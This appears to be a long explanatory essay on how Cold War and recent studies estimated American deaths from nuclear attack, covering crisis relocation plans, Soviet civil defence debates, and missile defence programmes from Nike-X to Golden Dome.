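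James Schlesinger, whose low estimates for a limited attack had met strong doubt in the Senate, argued to Congress in February 1975 that evacuating the cities could save some 70 million more lives in an all-out attack than shelters near home would. He also proposed a smaller evacuation of the areas around military bases, which he thought could hold deaths from fallout in a limited attack to "well under one million".

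That second figure was due more to shelter than to evacuation. Sullivan and colleagues found that only about 7 million people would be at risk from the blast and heat of an attack on nuclear forces, and that fallout elsewhere would cause most of the deaths. Schlesinger attached the condition that people in the communities most exposed to fallout would use shelters effectively.

### Why one official total is twice the other

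Evacuation moves people away from blast and fire, but fallout can still reach them. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed the gap between the two agencies' estimates, 20 million deaths and 40 to 55 million, mainly to different assumptions about how well evacuees would be sheltered from fallout.

The Defense Department's attack also produced more fallout because it had a larger share of ground bursts, but this probably mattered less than shelter. *Candidate U.S. Civil Defense Programs* (Sullivan, Heller and Aldridge, 1978) estimated about 20 million deaths with relocation, or 10 percent of the population, even though its attack on military, industrial and residential areas consisted entirely of ground bursts. Without relocation or a large programme of blast shelters, it estimated 130 to 170 million deaths. The civil defence agency, whose own estimate with relocation was also 20 million,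 paid for the study and ran the calculation on its own computer model, so the two estimates are not independent.

Boeing, the aircraft and missile manufacturer, had published a clearer test in 1977, which the 1978 report summarises. It estimated that a Soviet retaliation causing very heavy fallout would kill 70 to 75 percent of Americans if no one evacuated. With a full evacuation, about 30 percent would die if the evacuees had no shelters, and about 13 percent if they had built improvised ones. Evacuation without shelter therefore more than halved the deaths, and improvised shelters more than halved them again.

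According to the 1978 report, evacuation would achieve its full benefit only if shelters in the host areas had a protection factor of 50 or better. If the Princeton group's factors of 3 and 10 are closer to the truth, the civil defence agency's estimate of 20 million is much too low. The 1978 calculation also used the old official LD50 of about 450 rads. The choice of LD50 matters more after an evacuation, when fallout is the chief danger to most of the population.

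The dispute over fire, by contrast, matters less once the cities are mostly empty, though it still affects estimates of deaths among the people left behind. The 1978 analysts assumed that 80 percent of the residents of risk areas would leave, 14 percent would refuse or be unable to go, and 6 percent would stay, perhaps in shifts, to run essential services. They left out deaths from fire, citing studies that put these at 1 to 4 percent of the people in burning areas. Postol would have counted nearly everyone in those areas as dead.

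### Where the 80 percent came from

In the early 1980s FEMA said relocation could allow up to 80 percent of Americans to survive the attack itself, compared with about 40 percent under existing preparations. GAO repeated the figures in its 1984 report but said it had not evaluated the assumptions behind them.

Critics traced the 80 percent figure to CRP-2B, a crisis relocation planning scenario from the mid-1970s in which 6,559 megatons explode on military, industrial and urban targets. In a 1999 book on official disaster plans, the sociologist Lee Clarke quoted a Pentagon official, Charles Estes, on where the number came from. The planners had assumed from the start that 80 percent of people in the target areas would evacuate and survive. Estes called this "an entering assumption" and said it was based on the opinions of civil defence managers, academics and contractors. Members of Congress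 and other officials nevertheless quoted it as the result of a study.

*Survival of the Relocated Population of the U.S. After a Nuclear Attack* (Haaland, Chester and Wigner, 1976), written at Oak Ridge National Laboratory under contract to the civil defence agency, uses the CRP-2B attack scenario. The agency instructed the researchers to assume that the relocation plans had been carried out and that people had, and used, protection against radiation. A computer program assigned 89.6 million people to host areas, which put about 90 percent of the population beyond the reach of blast and fire. The report concludes that these people "would therefore survive through the attack period". It was reasonable to start from a given number of survivors because the report's purpose was to work out how to keep them alive in the following weeks, but the report is not evidence that so many would survive.

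The later estimates are less circular. In the 1978 study, a computer calculated deaths from a specified attack, which gave a survival rate of around 90 percent. But the agency's staff and its social science contractors guessed the share of people who would evacuate, which Sullivan and his co-authors acknowledged was "uncertain and scenario-dependent". The study also assumed the quality of the evacuees' shelter, and these two inputs largely determine the survival rate.

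FEMA and Estes also meant different things by 80 percent. FEMA meant the share of all Americans who would survive, and Estes meant the share of people in target areas who would evacuate and survive. The 1979 report by Sullivan and colleagues uses the figure in FEMA's sense. It estimates that the programme the defence secretary had recommended, with working communications, trained staff and radiation monitoring, could at its full potential achieve "some 80 percent survival" under a heavy attack, whereas plans that existed only on paper would save about half as many lives.

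### The same argument about Soviet civil defence

The Soviet Union had its own evacuation plans, which assigned each city resident a place on a collective farm. Schlesinger wanted an American equivalent partly because the Soviet Union might empty its cities during a crisis to intimidate the United States. Whether a Soviet evacuation would work therefore mattered to American strategy, and in 1978 two American agencies published very different answers.

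The CIA reported in July that a worst-case American attack could kill or injure well over 100 million Soviet citizens, but that a few days of evacuation and sheltering could cut this by more than half. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded in December that civil defence could do little to mitigate a major attack. Boeing's analysts had been more optimistic than either. The Office of Technology Assessment set out the estimates:

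| Source | What happens | Soviet toll |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Full evacuation, hasty shelters | 2 percent of the population dead |
| Boeing | Full evacuation, no fallout protection | 8 percent dead |
| CIA | A week of preparation | Low tens of millions killed or injured |
| Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | Evacuation | 25–35 million dead |
| Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | Evacuation, and the United States attacks the evacuees | About 50 million dead |
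| Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | Complete evacuation, and the United States uses its reserve weapons to kill as many as possible | 70–85 million dead |

The CIA's range covers casualties and the arms control agency's covers deaths alone, so the two are further apart than they look. Much of the disagreement was again about shelter. The arms control agency assumed that between one-third and two-thirds of the evacuees would have little protection against fallout, while more optimistic analysts thought that one or two weeks' notice would let nearly everyone dig shelters. Boeing also considered a cruder evacuation, in which people walked away from the cities for a day. It estimated that 27 percent of the population would die if people dug no shelters and 4 percent if they did.

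The arms control agency's highest figure is based on a different American objective. Analysts who expected the United States to keep aiming at factories and bases could accept that evacuation would save most city residents, but those who allowed for an attack on the evacuees could not. Better models of blast or radiation could not settle the disagreement, because it was about what people and governments would do.

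### Could Americans have done it?

The most detailed argument that relocated Americans could have survived after an attack comes from Haaland and colleagues at Oak Ridge. They thought the main dangers in the first weeks would be careless exposure to fallout and a shortage of food. The country stored enough grain to feed everyone for between several months and more than a year, but much of it was far from where the evacuees would be, and millions might starve unless shipments began within two or three weeks. They estimated that moving the grain would take no more than 2 percent of the country's 1970 rail capacity, or 6 percent of its trucking capacity. They expected at least 60 percent of trucks and trains to survive, along with several billion gallons of fuel.

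These are strong arguments that the physical means would exist. But they depend on the federal government being able to organise the shipments, which Haaland and colleagues called essential, and on people knowing when it was safe to go outside. The report estimates that the country needed about 12.2 million dosimeters, small instruments that record a person's radiation dose, but had only 2.7 million. Haaland and colleagues also warned that shelters might need higher protection factors than they had been told to assume, because fallout in CRP-2B was more severe than in most earlier scenarios.

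Supporters of evacuation had some evidence that people would go. The social scientists whom Sullivan, Heller and Aldridge consulted expected overwhelming cooperation, partly because people had cooperated in evacuations before natural disasters. The 1978 report estimates that 60 to 70 percent of the people in risk areas could get out within a day and more than 95 percent within three days, with New York taking about three and a half. These estimates cover only the time needed to leave, and host areas would still have had to house, feed and shelter the arrivals.

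Nobody had tried an evacuation like this in the United States. The Office of Technology Assessment called it "a staggering logistics problem" and thought evacuating the densely populated corridors from Boston to Washington and from Sacramento to San Diego might be impossible. Traffic could jam unless officials strictly controlled private cars, and people without cars could be stranded. Host towns might have too little food, water and medical care. Rehearsals would not have done much to resolve these doubts, since the 1978 analysts believed the public would not cooperate with a drill.

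Critics worried most about timing. An attack while people were on the roads might kill more than if nobody had moved. The Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group opposed to the plan, added in *President Reagan's Civil Defense Program* (1982) that if the evacuation succeeded but the attack did not come for several weeks, the host areas would run short of supplies. The group also doubted that a family of four could fit tools, building materials and two weeks' food and water into a car, or build a good shelter in severe weather. Supporters conceded that frozen ground would be a difficulty in the northern states for several months of the year. Time's *Dig a Hole* described many of FEMA's ideas as "starkly irrational".

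Ordering an evacuation could also make a crisis worse, because Moscow might see it as preparation for war. Early government research suggested that even if the crisis passed and everyone went home, the economic effects could last one to three years. A president would therefore have good reason to delay the order, which would use up the days that the plan needed.

An enemy could also change the attack in response. Sullivan, Heller and Aldridge calculated that if Soviet planners knew the American relocation plans and aimed at the evacuees, deaths would rise from about 10 percent of the population to between 20 and 30 percent. That is still far below the 60 to 80 percent the same model gave if everyone stayed in place. The supporters' best argument was that, given enough time, leaving was better than staying under nearly every assumption about the enemy. But the calculation starts after the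 evacuees have arrived and found shelter, so it doesn't cover an attack that catches them on the way. It also leaves out most indirect deaths, including those from later famine.

### How the programme ended

Presidents Carter and Reagan both backed relocation, and Congress wrote it into law in 1980. In 1982 the Reagan administration proposed a seven-year, $4.2 billion civil defence plan built around it, but Congress never funded the plan at that level. FEMA asked for $252 million for the first year and got $148 million, then asked for $254 million and got $169 million.

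By the autumn of 1983 state planners had finished 1,489 of the 3,135 basic plans for moving and receiving people, according to GAO. The finished plans covered less than a third of the population at risk, because FEMA had started with the areas around missile and bomber bases and left the big cities, where evacuation could save the most lives, until later. Planners had finished none of the fuller plans for sustaining people once they arrived. FEMA counted only 39 local governments that had rejected relocation outright by June 1982, but others had done little to make their plans usable. The programmes to stock shelters and print instructions for the public had no money in 1983.

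GAO noted in a follow-up to its report that the National Security Council was soon reconsidering the place of civil defence in national security. Early in 1985 the White House budget office proposed cutting FEMA's civil defence budget from $181 million to $119 million. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute that supported the programme, concluded in *Is Ronald Reagan Abandoning Civil Defense?* (1985) that the proposed cut "apparently spells the effective end" of crisis relocation. Days after the proposal, Reagan used his State of the Union message to argue for the Strategic Defense Initiative, his research programme on destroying missiles before they reached the United States.

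## What did the Cold War studies of missile defence find?

Reagan's turn from evacuation to missile defence reopened a 1960s Pentagon debate. Pentagon analysts had calculated that interceptors could save tens of millions of lives in an all-out war if the Soviet Union did not respond to their deployment. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, was sure that it would respond and that Americans would end up no safer.

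### Damage limiting

The Pentagon used "damage limiting" to mean reducing the harm an enemy could do to the American population and industry if deterrence failed. It came second to "assured destruction", the ability to destroy the Soviet Union in retaliation even after a surprise attack. McNamara wrote in the 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that assured destruction had to work in almost any circumstances, whereas damage limiting forces "cannot and need not work with near perfection". A defence that let many warheads through could therefore still be worth its cost.

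The Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces* compared a balanced programme, of which interceptors were only one part, to a series of sieves. American missiles and bombers would destroy some Soviet weapons before launch, defences would destroy others on the way, and shelters would protect people from the rest. A gap in one sieve could make another nearly useless. For example, the country had spent heavily on defences against bombers, which did little good once the Soviet Union also had missiles.

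Deaths do not fall in proportion to the warheads a defence stops. The department estimated how many Americans would die if a given number of ten-megaton warheads exploded on the country in 1970, when it expected the population to be 210 million:

| Warheads that explode | Deaths with limited fallout shelter | Deaths with a nationwide shelter programme |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88 million | 53 million |
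| 200 | 116 million | 74 million |
| 400 | 143 million | 95 million |
| 800 | 164 million | 118 million |

Stopping half of 800 warheads would therefore prevent far fewer than half of the deaths. The department attributed this to the concentration of Americans in large cities, which the first hundred warheads would already have destroyed. The table assumes that the warheads that get through are those aimed at the most populated places. A defence that concentrated on those places would prevent more deaths, and the later plans were designed to do this.

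The department also estimated how many people would die at each level of extra spending. With none, 163 million would die. Spending about $5 billion on fallout shelters would cut this to 120 million. A $10 billion programme would cut it to 82 million if the Soviet Union held back its attack on cities until the United States had retaliated, because American missiles could then destroy some of the waiting Soviet weapons on the ground. If the Soviet Union attacked the cities at the start, 118 million would die, only 2 million fewer than with the $5 billion shelter programme.

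Only the two largest budgets, $20 billion and $30 billion, included missile defence. At those budgets, estimated deaths from a delayed attack fell to 59 million and 41 million respectively. The analysts assumed that every new system would work essentially as designed. Even so, the department thought near-perfect protection was impossible against the forces it expected the Soviet Union to have.

### McNamara's figures for Nike-X

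The Army had been working on missile defence since 1955. Its first system, Nike-Zeus, could follow only a few targets at a time, and Eisenhower refused to put it into production before it had passed its tests. Its successor, Nike-X, had faster radars and two types of nuclear-armed interceptor. The long-range Spartan could cover a wide region, and the short-range Sprint would defend a single city or base.

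In 1967 McNamara gave estimates for two versions of the system, which Time's *The ABM* reported. Without a defence, up to 120 million Americans might die in an all-out attack. A system costing $12.2 billion might reduce that to 40 million, and one costing $21.7 billion to 30 million. The second system cost $9.5 billion more and saved another 10 million people. (The same number turns up in NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Nuclear Power*, but there it refers to the 120 million Soviet citizens whom McNamara said American forces could kill in retaliation.)

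These estimates held Soviet forces as they were. McNamara had already worked out what might happen if they changed, in a second paper to Johnson in late 1966. It has the same title as the first, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, but deals only with Nike-X. Posture A was a thin defence of the whole country with Sprints around the 25 largest cities, and Posture B had many more Sprints and covered 50 cities. Both included better bomber defences and more fallout shelters. The paper gives estimated American deaths in 1976:

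| American programme | Soviet Union strikes first, no response to Nike-X | Soviet Union strikes first, after responding | United States strikes first, no response to Nike-X | United States strikes first, after Soviet response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Nike-X | 100 million | 100 million | 80 million | 80 million |
| Posture A | 15 million | 90 million | 15 million | 75 million |
| Posture B | 10 million | 75 million | 5 million | 70 million |

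The Soviet Union was assumed to respond to Posture A with 200 additional missiles and to Posture B with 650. In his earlier memorandum, McNamara estimated that these missiles would cost the Soviet Union about $10 billion and $20 billion respectively over ten years, roughly what he expected the United States to pay for each posture based on estimates at the time. He warned that the American systems would probably cost 50 to 100 percent more than estimated, and that political pressure to protect more cities would push spending towards $40 billion over ten years.

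McNamara called the assumption that the Soviet Union would not respond "most unrealistic". He believed that it, like the United States, relied on being able to retaliate after a first strike. If Nike-X cut American deaths from that retaliation from 80 million to 5 or 15 million, he expected Soviet leaders to think they had lost their deterrent and to build up their forces until they regained it. "In that event, we would be no better off than we were before," he wrote.

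His table doesn't quite show this. With Posture B, a Soviet first strike kills 25 million fewer Americans even after the Soviet Union has responded. This seems to be because the extra missiles were meant to restore Soviet retaliation, which they nearly did, but didn't fully restore the damage of a first strike. McNamara would have answered that 75 million deaths is still a national catastrophe, and that the Soviet Union didn't have to stop at 650 missiles. That is reasonable, but it is a judgement about what counts as a meaningful reduction, and someone could accept all his figures and still want to save the 25 million.

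It was also unclear whether the Soviet Union could respond at low cost. Kent (2008), *Thinking About America's Defense*, is the memoir of an air force general who led an earlier major study of damage limiting. That study found that a larger attack could overwhelm any defence at less expense. McNamara's 1966 figures were more equivocal, because the cost depended on how many Americans Soviet leaders thought they had to be able to kill in retaliation to deter the United States. If 22 million was enough, they would need to spend only $1 to offset every $4 of American spending. At 44 million the costs were equal, and at 66 million the Soviet Union would have to spend about $1.67 for each American dollar. McNamara told Johnson that December that Soviet planners would want about 80 million. At that level the Soviet Union would have been spending more than the United States, so his conclusion depended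 on Soviet determination rather than a cost advantage.

The estimates with a defence are also probably the least reliable in the table. They count only deaths from blast and fallout, and leave out those from firestorms, disease and the general disruption of life, according to a footnote. How a model treats fire matters most when few weapons explode, so the omission may distort the estimates of 10 and 15 million deaths more than the estimate of 100 million. McNamara added that the results were "highly sensitive" to small changes in the attack or in the size of the forces. That may be why the lower totals rose from 15 and 10 million in the 1966 paper to 40 and 30 million in the 1967 estimates, though the systems cost only slightly more.

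### The case for building it

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted Posture A. General Earle Wheeler, their chairman, told Johnson at a meeting in Texas on 6 December 1966 that Nike-X might save 30 to 50 million lives, according to the State Department's *Draft Notes of Meeting* (1966). *Time* later quoted him as saying that a full system might save 50 to 80 million. Neither claim exceeds McNamara's own 1967 estimate that the cheaper system would reduce deaths by 80 million if the Soviet force did not change.

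McNamara and the generals disagreed about how the Soviet Union would respond. Wheeler said that nobody could predict this confidently. He thought a response would cost the Soviet Union a great deal of money and leave its planners unsure what an attack would achieve, which would deter them further. He also argued that not building the system would deny many Americans a chance to survive. General Harold Johnson, the army's chief of staff, said that a defence would reduce American casualties. McNamara "completely disagreed". He thought it "inconceivable" that the Soviet Union would not react, and said it would restore its ability to inflict those casualties. Johnson replied that there were limits to what it could do.

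When the president put the question to a group of scientists, some went further than McNamara. In the White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967), Jerome Wiesner, who would later chair the Senate's review of fallout deaths, argued that missile defences on both sides would lead to more deaths in a war because each country, to be certain of overcoming the other's defence, would build more weapons than it needed. Herbert York, a former Pentagon research director, agreed. He said that fewer lives would be at risk if the defence were the last move in the arms race, but he did not expect it to be.

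Neither man estimated the extra deaths. Their best evidence was how the United States itself had behaved. Wiesner pointed out that it had enlarged its bomber force in response to Soviet air defences. At the Texas meeting McNamara had said much the same about missiles, that the United States had more than made up for the new Soviet defences and that these "have not saved Soviet lives". The air force's chief of staff, General John McConnell, concluded instead that the Soviet defences had at least imposed heavy costs on the United States.

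A more careful argument for building came from the Defense Science Board's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1966), the work of a panel of outside scientists and engineers who advised the Pentagon. They accepted that a complicated system taking many years to build might be out of date by the time it was ready. They proposed a simpler one, at about $6 billion including five years of operation, which the country could deploy before the Soviet Union had time to adapt and could then keep improving. The panel estimated American deaths, in millions, from attacks of different sizes:

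| Interceptors that work | 250 missiles | 500 missiles | 750 missiles | 1,000 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55–60 | 75–125 | 90–140 | 100–145 |
| 1,000 | 15–20 | 25–40 | 40–65 | 50–85 |
| 2,000 | 10–15 | 20–25 | 25–40 | 35–50 |

The panel assumed that the defence worked ideally, that each interceptor could destroy one missile, that each missile carried a single warhead, and that fallout shelters were as effective as the civil defence office said. Even then, it estimated that 250 missiles would kill 10 to 15 million people despite 2,000 interceptors, presumably because the interceptors would be spread around the country and those in one region could not always help another. All the missiles in the table are aimed at the population, but the panel thought a real first strike would use many of them against American nuclear forces, which would reduce deaths.

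The table is therefore an estimate of what a perfect system could do against the missiles of 1966, and the panel said that any estimate of actual protection was very uncertain. Its timetable left no time to learn from full-scale tests before the system was finished. The panel also conceded that the defence might not stay effective against a changing Soviet force "indefinitely with confidence except at great cost". It still wanted to go ahead with the system, partly because the defence would remain useful against China.

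### China, Sentinel and Safeguard

China tested a nuclear-armed missile in October 1966, and American officials expected it to have a small number of missiles able to reach the United States by the mid-1970s. McNamara's objection to Nike-X was much weaker for such an arsenal, because China would find it far harder than the Soviet Union to outbuild the defence. In late 1966 he estimated that a Chinese force of 25 missiles would kill 5 million Americans without a defence and none with a "light" one costing about $4 billion. A force of 75 missiles would kill 10 million without the defence and 1 million with it. The same system would reduce deaths from a Soviet attack only from 100 million to 85 million, and he thought the Soviet Union could cancel out even that reduction with a limited, low-cost response.

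The scientists were not persuaded. Wiesner told Johnson that ordinary deterrence would work against China as it did against the Soviet Union. McNamara called the decision on a light system "marginal". He also said, "Once you start you are pregnant," because he feared that it would be nearly impossible to stop the system from growing.

In September 1967 he nevertheless announced a light defence against China, which the Pentagon named Sentinel. Many residents of the cities chosen for interceptors objected to having nuclear weapons nearby, and in March 1969 President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used much the same equipment mainly to protect American missile silos.

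The Department of Defense's *FY 73 Safeguard Rationale* (1972) lists the purposes Nixon gave for Safeguard, which were to protect American missiles against a Soviet attack, the public against a Chinese attack, and the country against an accidental launch. He said Safeguard could reduce deaths from a Chinese or accidental attack "to a minimum level". That depended on building all 12 planned sites. By 1972 Congress had authorised construction at only two, both beside missile fields, in North Dakota and Montana. Sites like these could protect the American ability to retaliate, but they would not directly protect most of the population.

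The department reported that 19 of the first 23 tests had succeeded, two of them only partly. In most of the successful interceptions it describes, one or two interceptors met a single incoming target, so they are weak evidence of how the system would have coped with hundreds. McNamara had warned in 1966 that only computers could simulate a large attack. China developed long-range missiles more slowly than he had expected. In 1972 the department thought China might have 10 to 25 of them by 1975, but probably later.

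In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two missile defence sites. Two years later they reduced the limit to one. The US site, in North Dakota, became fully operational in 1975, and the Army shut it down within months.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative funded research on lasers, sensors and interceptors, many of them to be based in space. Reagan's words suggested a goal far more ambitious than limiting damage, and critics judged the programme by that goal.

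Daugherty, Levi and von Hippel, who compared the two models of fire deaths in 1986, complained that people on either side of the missile defence debate rarely estimated how many lives a defence would save. They judged a defence using their own estimate that 100 one-megaton explosions could kill up to 56 million people. They estimated that the Soviet Union had about 9,000 long-range warheads, so a defence that intercepted 99 percent of them would let through about 90. They concluded that even this "might not protect the United States against potential catastrophe".

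The figure of 56 million assumes the widest fire, and the overpressure model gives about a quarter of that. The comparison also assumes that the warheads that get through are large and explode over the most damaging places. In an attack of thousands of warheads, many would be aimed at missile silos in thinly populated areas. If a defence stopped 99 percent of the warheads at random, some of those that got through would be aimed at silos rather than cities, so the typical toll would be lower. But even the low estimates are in the millions, and no engineer had shown how to stop anything like 99 percent of a Soviet attack.

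Supporters mostly replied that 99 percent was the wrong test. Fred Hoffman, a strategist who led a study for the Pentagon in 1983, argued that a partial defence would strengthen deterrence, because Soviet planners could no longer count on destroying the military targets that made an attack worthwhile. Wheeler had made a similar argument in 1966. If this argument is right, the main benefit is a lower chance of war, which estimates of deaths in an attack can't measure.

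Colin Gray and Keith Payne, strategists who favoured stronger defences, defended damage limiting directly. They argued in 1980 that attacks on Soviet forces, combined with civil, air and missile defence, could hold American casualties to about 20 million, a level they thought the country could survive. Their critics thought that leaders who believed this might be more willing to risk a war. The two sides were making different comparisons. A toll of 20 million would be a catastrophe compared with no war, but it is far below the 76 to 145 million deaths that government studies in the 1970s expected from an all-out attack, even with people in shelters near home.

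The administration also took up McNamara's question about cost. In February 1985 Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, said the United States should deploy a defence only if it could survive an attack and if adding to it cost less than the extra Soviet weapons needed to offset the addition. No design met that standard during the Cold War. In 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed, the Clinton administration renamed the programme's office the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization and made defence against shorter-range missiles its first priority.

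## What do recent studies say missile defence would save?

Two recent studies, both by physicians who campaign for the abolition of nuclear weapons, estimate how many Americans a large attack would threaten if missile defence stopped part of it. In the first, stopping 30 percent of an attack on cities lowers the average death toll from 97 million to 68 million. In the second, 75 million people live in the areas that burn even when a defence stops 80 percent of the warheads. The government does not appear to have published its own estimate, and the defence it operates today is far smaller than either study assumes.

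### The system in place and the one on order

The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and two years later switched on the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, which tries to hit warheads as they coast through space. The system has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California and was built to stop a handful of missiles from a country such as North Korea. Even a moderate-sized attack would overwhelm it, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. Under the Biden administration's 2022 Missile Defense Review, the United States relied on the threat of retaliation to deter Russia and China.

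On 27 January 2025 President Trump set a much larger goal when he ordered an "Iron Dome for America" to protect the country from missile attack by any adversary, including Russia and China. The project was named after the Israeli system that shoots down short-range rockets, and the Pentagon now calls it Golden Dome. That May, Trump said it would end the missile threat forever, and he expected it to take three years, cost $175 billion and be "very close to 100%" effective (Moric 2025, *Dome of Delusion*).

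General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who is in charge of Golden Dome, said in September 2026 that its first stage, due by 2028, would link existing systems to protect against a surprise attack on national leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation" (Arms Control Association, *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, 2026). The first stage is therefore not meant for the kind of attack estimated to kill tens of millions of people. A second stage, due by 2035, would add new technologies.

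The most ambitious part of the plan, a fleet of interceptors in orbit, is at an early stage. Twelve contractors passed ground tests in the summer of 2026, and flight tests begin in 2027. Funding has become less certain. Congress provided about $24 billion for missile defence in a special budget bill in July 2025, and the administration requested about $17 billion more for Golden Dome through another such bill for 2027. In November 2026 the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee cut that request in its draft bill (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). In the same week the programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said work was continuing with money from the 2026 budget (DefenseScoop, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*).

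### What $1.2 trillion might stop

The nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office (CBO) published *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* on 12 May 2026 at the request of Jeff Merkley, a Democratic senator and fierce critic of Golden Dome. The Pentagon had not released its design, so CBO's analysts drew up a "notional" system that could do roughly what Trump's order required. They estimated that developing, deploying and running it for 20 years would cost about $1.2 trillion in 2026 dollars.

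That system has four layers. About 7,800 satellites would carry interceptors in orbit, two layers of long-range ground-based interceptors would cover wide areas, and 35 regional sites would defend smaller ones. The satellites are meant to stop up to 10 intercontinental missiles launched at nearly the same time. They would cost $743 billion, about 60 percent of the total, partly because each would last only five years.

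CBO thought the whole system could "fully engage" an attack by a regional adversary such as North Korea, or a small one by Russia or China. This means that the system has enough interceptors to fire at every missile, but CBO noted that to "fully engage" missiles is not to "fully defeat" them, and the term does not give the share that would be hit. A full-scale Russian or Chinese attack could overwhelm the system, which CBO said would not be "an impenetrable shield", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

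Guetlein estimates that Golden Dome will cost $185 billion over ten years. He says outside estimates rest on wrong assumptions about a largely classified design, and in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Pushes Back on CBO’s Trillion-Dollar Golden Dome Estimate* he objected to extrapolating from the cost of past systems. CBO said its estimate may be higher because the Pentagon is planning a more limited system, or because it expects other parts of the defence budget to pay for much of the system. A system smaller than the one CBO assessed would presumably stop fewer warheads and so save fewer lives.

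### Five hundred warheads aimed at cities

Helfand and colleagues, whose 2,000-warhead scenario gave 52 million deaths, also calculated the effect of a national missile defence. In 2002 they expected Russia's long-range force to shrink to fewer than 1,000 warheads within a decade. They assumed that Russia would respond to a US defence by aiming 500 warheads of 550 kilotons at the places where most people live, so that it could still inflict unacceptable losses.

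As in their first scenario, a quarter of the warheads fail for technical reasons and nearly everyone inside the fire zones dies. This time all the explosions are air bursts, so there is no significant local fallout and shelter from radiation makes no difference. If every warhead worked and nothing intercepted any of them, 132 million people would die. To represent a defence, the physicians took the warheads that remained after failures, removed 10, 20 or 30 percent of them at random, and repeated the calculation many times:

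| Share of incoming warheads intercepted | Average deaths in fire zones | Highest deaths in any calculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97 million | 111 million |
| 10 percent | 87 million | 111 million |
| 20 percent | 78 million | 106 million |
| 30 percent | 68 million | 100 million |

The percentages are shares of the 375 warheads that would otherwise have exploded. On average, stopping 30 percent of the warheads prevents 30 percent of the deaths, or about 29 million, and the other rows follow the same pattern. These averages contradict Helfand and colleagues' statement that a defence, "somewhat unexpectedly", would not reduce deaths by very much. Their method should produce proportional savings, because they placed the explosions so that no two fire zones overlapped and removed warheads at random. Each warhead stopped therefore prevents, on average, an equal share of the deaths.

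Deaths can fall more slowly than the number of explosions when fire zones overlap. The physicians noted that many zones overlapped in their 2,000-warhead scenario, so losing a quarter of the warheads to malfunctions did not cut casualties by a quarter. They did not test a defence against that attack, but by their reasoning, intercepting warheads at random would also reduce deaths by a smaller proportion than explosions, because a second explosion would often kill the people whom the first interception had spared. The Pentagon's tables of the 1960s gave a similar result because the Pentagon assumed that the warheads aimed at the most crowded places got through.

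The right-hand column better supports the physicians' pessimism. Its figures fall by only about a tenth, and the physicians used them to say that 100 million people might die even with almost a third of the warheads intercepted. But each figure is the worst result from a series of random draws, in which the warheads that got through happened to be over the largest populations. The maximum is even slightly higher with 10 percent interception than with none, which can only be chance. The averages are a better guide to what a defence would do.

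The choice of targets affects the death toll more than interception does. The 500 warheads kill almost twice as many people as the 2,000, because most of the 2,000 are aimed at missile silos in thinly populated areas. Even when a defence stops 30 percent of the smaller attack, the toll is 16 million higher than in the larger attack with no defence. A reader comparing the two scenarios could conclude that building a defence increases deaths.

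That conclusion holds only if Russia would aim at cities because of the defence and would otherwise mostly spare them. The physicians' assumption is a version of McNamara's expectation that Soviet leaders would restore whatever damage a defence took away. Their evidence is Vladimir Putin's warning in 2000 that Russia would abandon its arms treaties if the United States broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The warning shows that Russia objected to a defence, but it is weak evidence of where Russian planners would aim. A government left with only a few hundred warheads might point them at cities whether or not the other side had interceptors, and then the defence would deserve credit for the 29 million.

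The scenario also assumed that Russia's force would shrink as the physicians expected. It did not, and the physicians' own count for 2026 is 1,718 deployed warheads. The assumed interception rate was generous from the start. The physicians described even 10 to 30 percent as far beyond what anyone then expected of the technology, and the system under discussion in 2002 was meant to counter fewer than 20 warheads.

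### Eighty percent interception

Helfand returned to the question as principal author of *Golden Dome or Golden Scam?*, which International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War published with two allied groups in May 2026. This time the physicians assumed that the defence would destroy 80 percent of incoming warheads, a rate they called almost certainly unrealistic and meant as a best case for Golden Dome. They also assumed that Russia could not afford to enlarge its force, would not bring back any of the nearly 3,000 warheads it keeps in storage, and would redirect all of its deployed warheads to American cities.

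They then counted 75 million people in the country's 132 largest population centres living where the heat of the explosions would set everything flammable alight.

The physicians explain that many people remain in danger, even though only one warhead in five gets through, because the attacker expects to lose warheads and plans for it. In their scenario the defence limits how many cities Russia can attack, but does little for the people in the cities that it does attack. The 2002 calculation instead assumes that interceptions are random and that the attacker makes no allowance for them. The physicians' scenario also assumes a lot about the attacker, who would have to know roughly how well a secret and untried system would perform.

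The physicians' 2026 figure counts the people whom an 80 percent defence might leave exposed. Readers cannot work out from it how many lives the defence would save, because the physicians gave no total for the same attack with no interception.

The 2026 count is also of residents of the fire zones, whereas the 2002 figures are deaths. The two are almost the same if nearly everyone in a fire zone dies, as the 2002 paper assumed. If not, the toll would be lower, and Postol trusted that assumption least for weapons of about 100 kilotons, the size of most of the Russian warheads in the 2026 count. People also leave home during the day, and the physicians made no allowance for warheads that fail, although in 2002 they had assumed that a quarter would. On the other hand, they left out everyone killed by blast and burns beyond the fire zones, which is why they called their figure conservative, and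 everyone who would die later, including those in a famine abroad.

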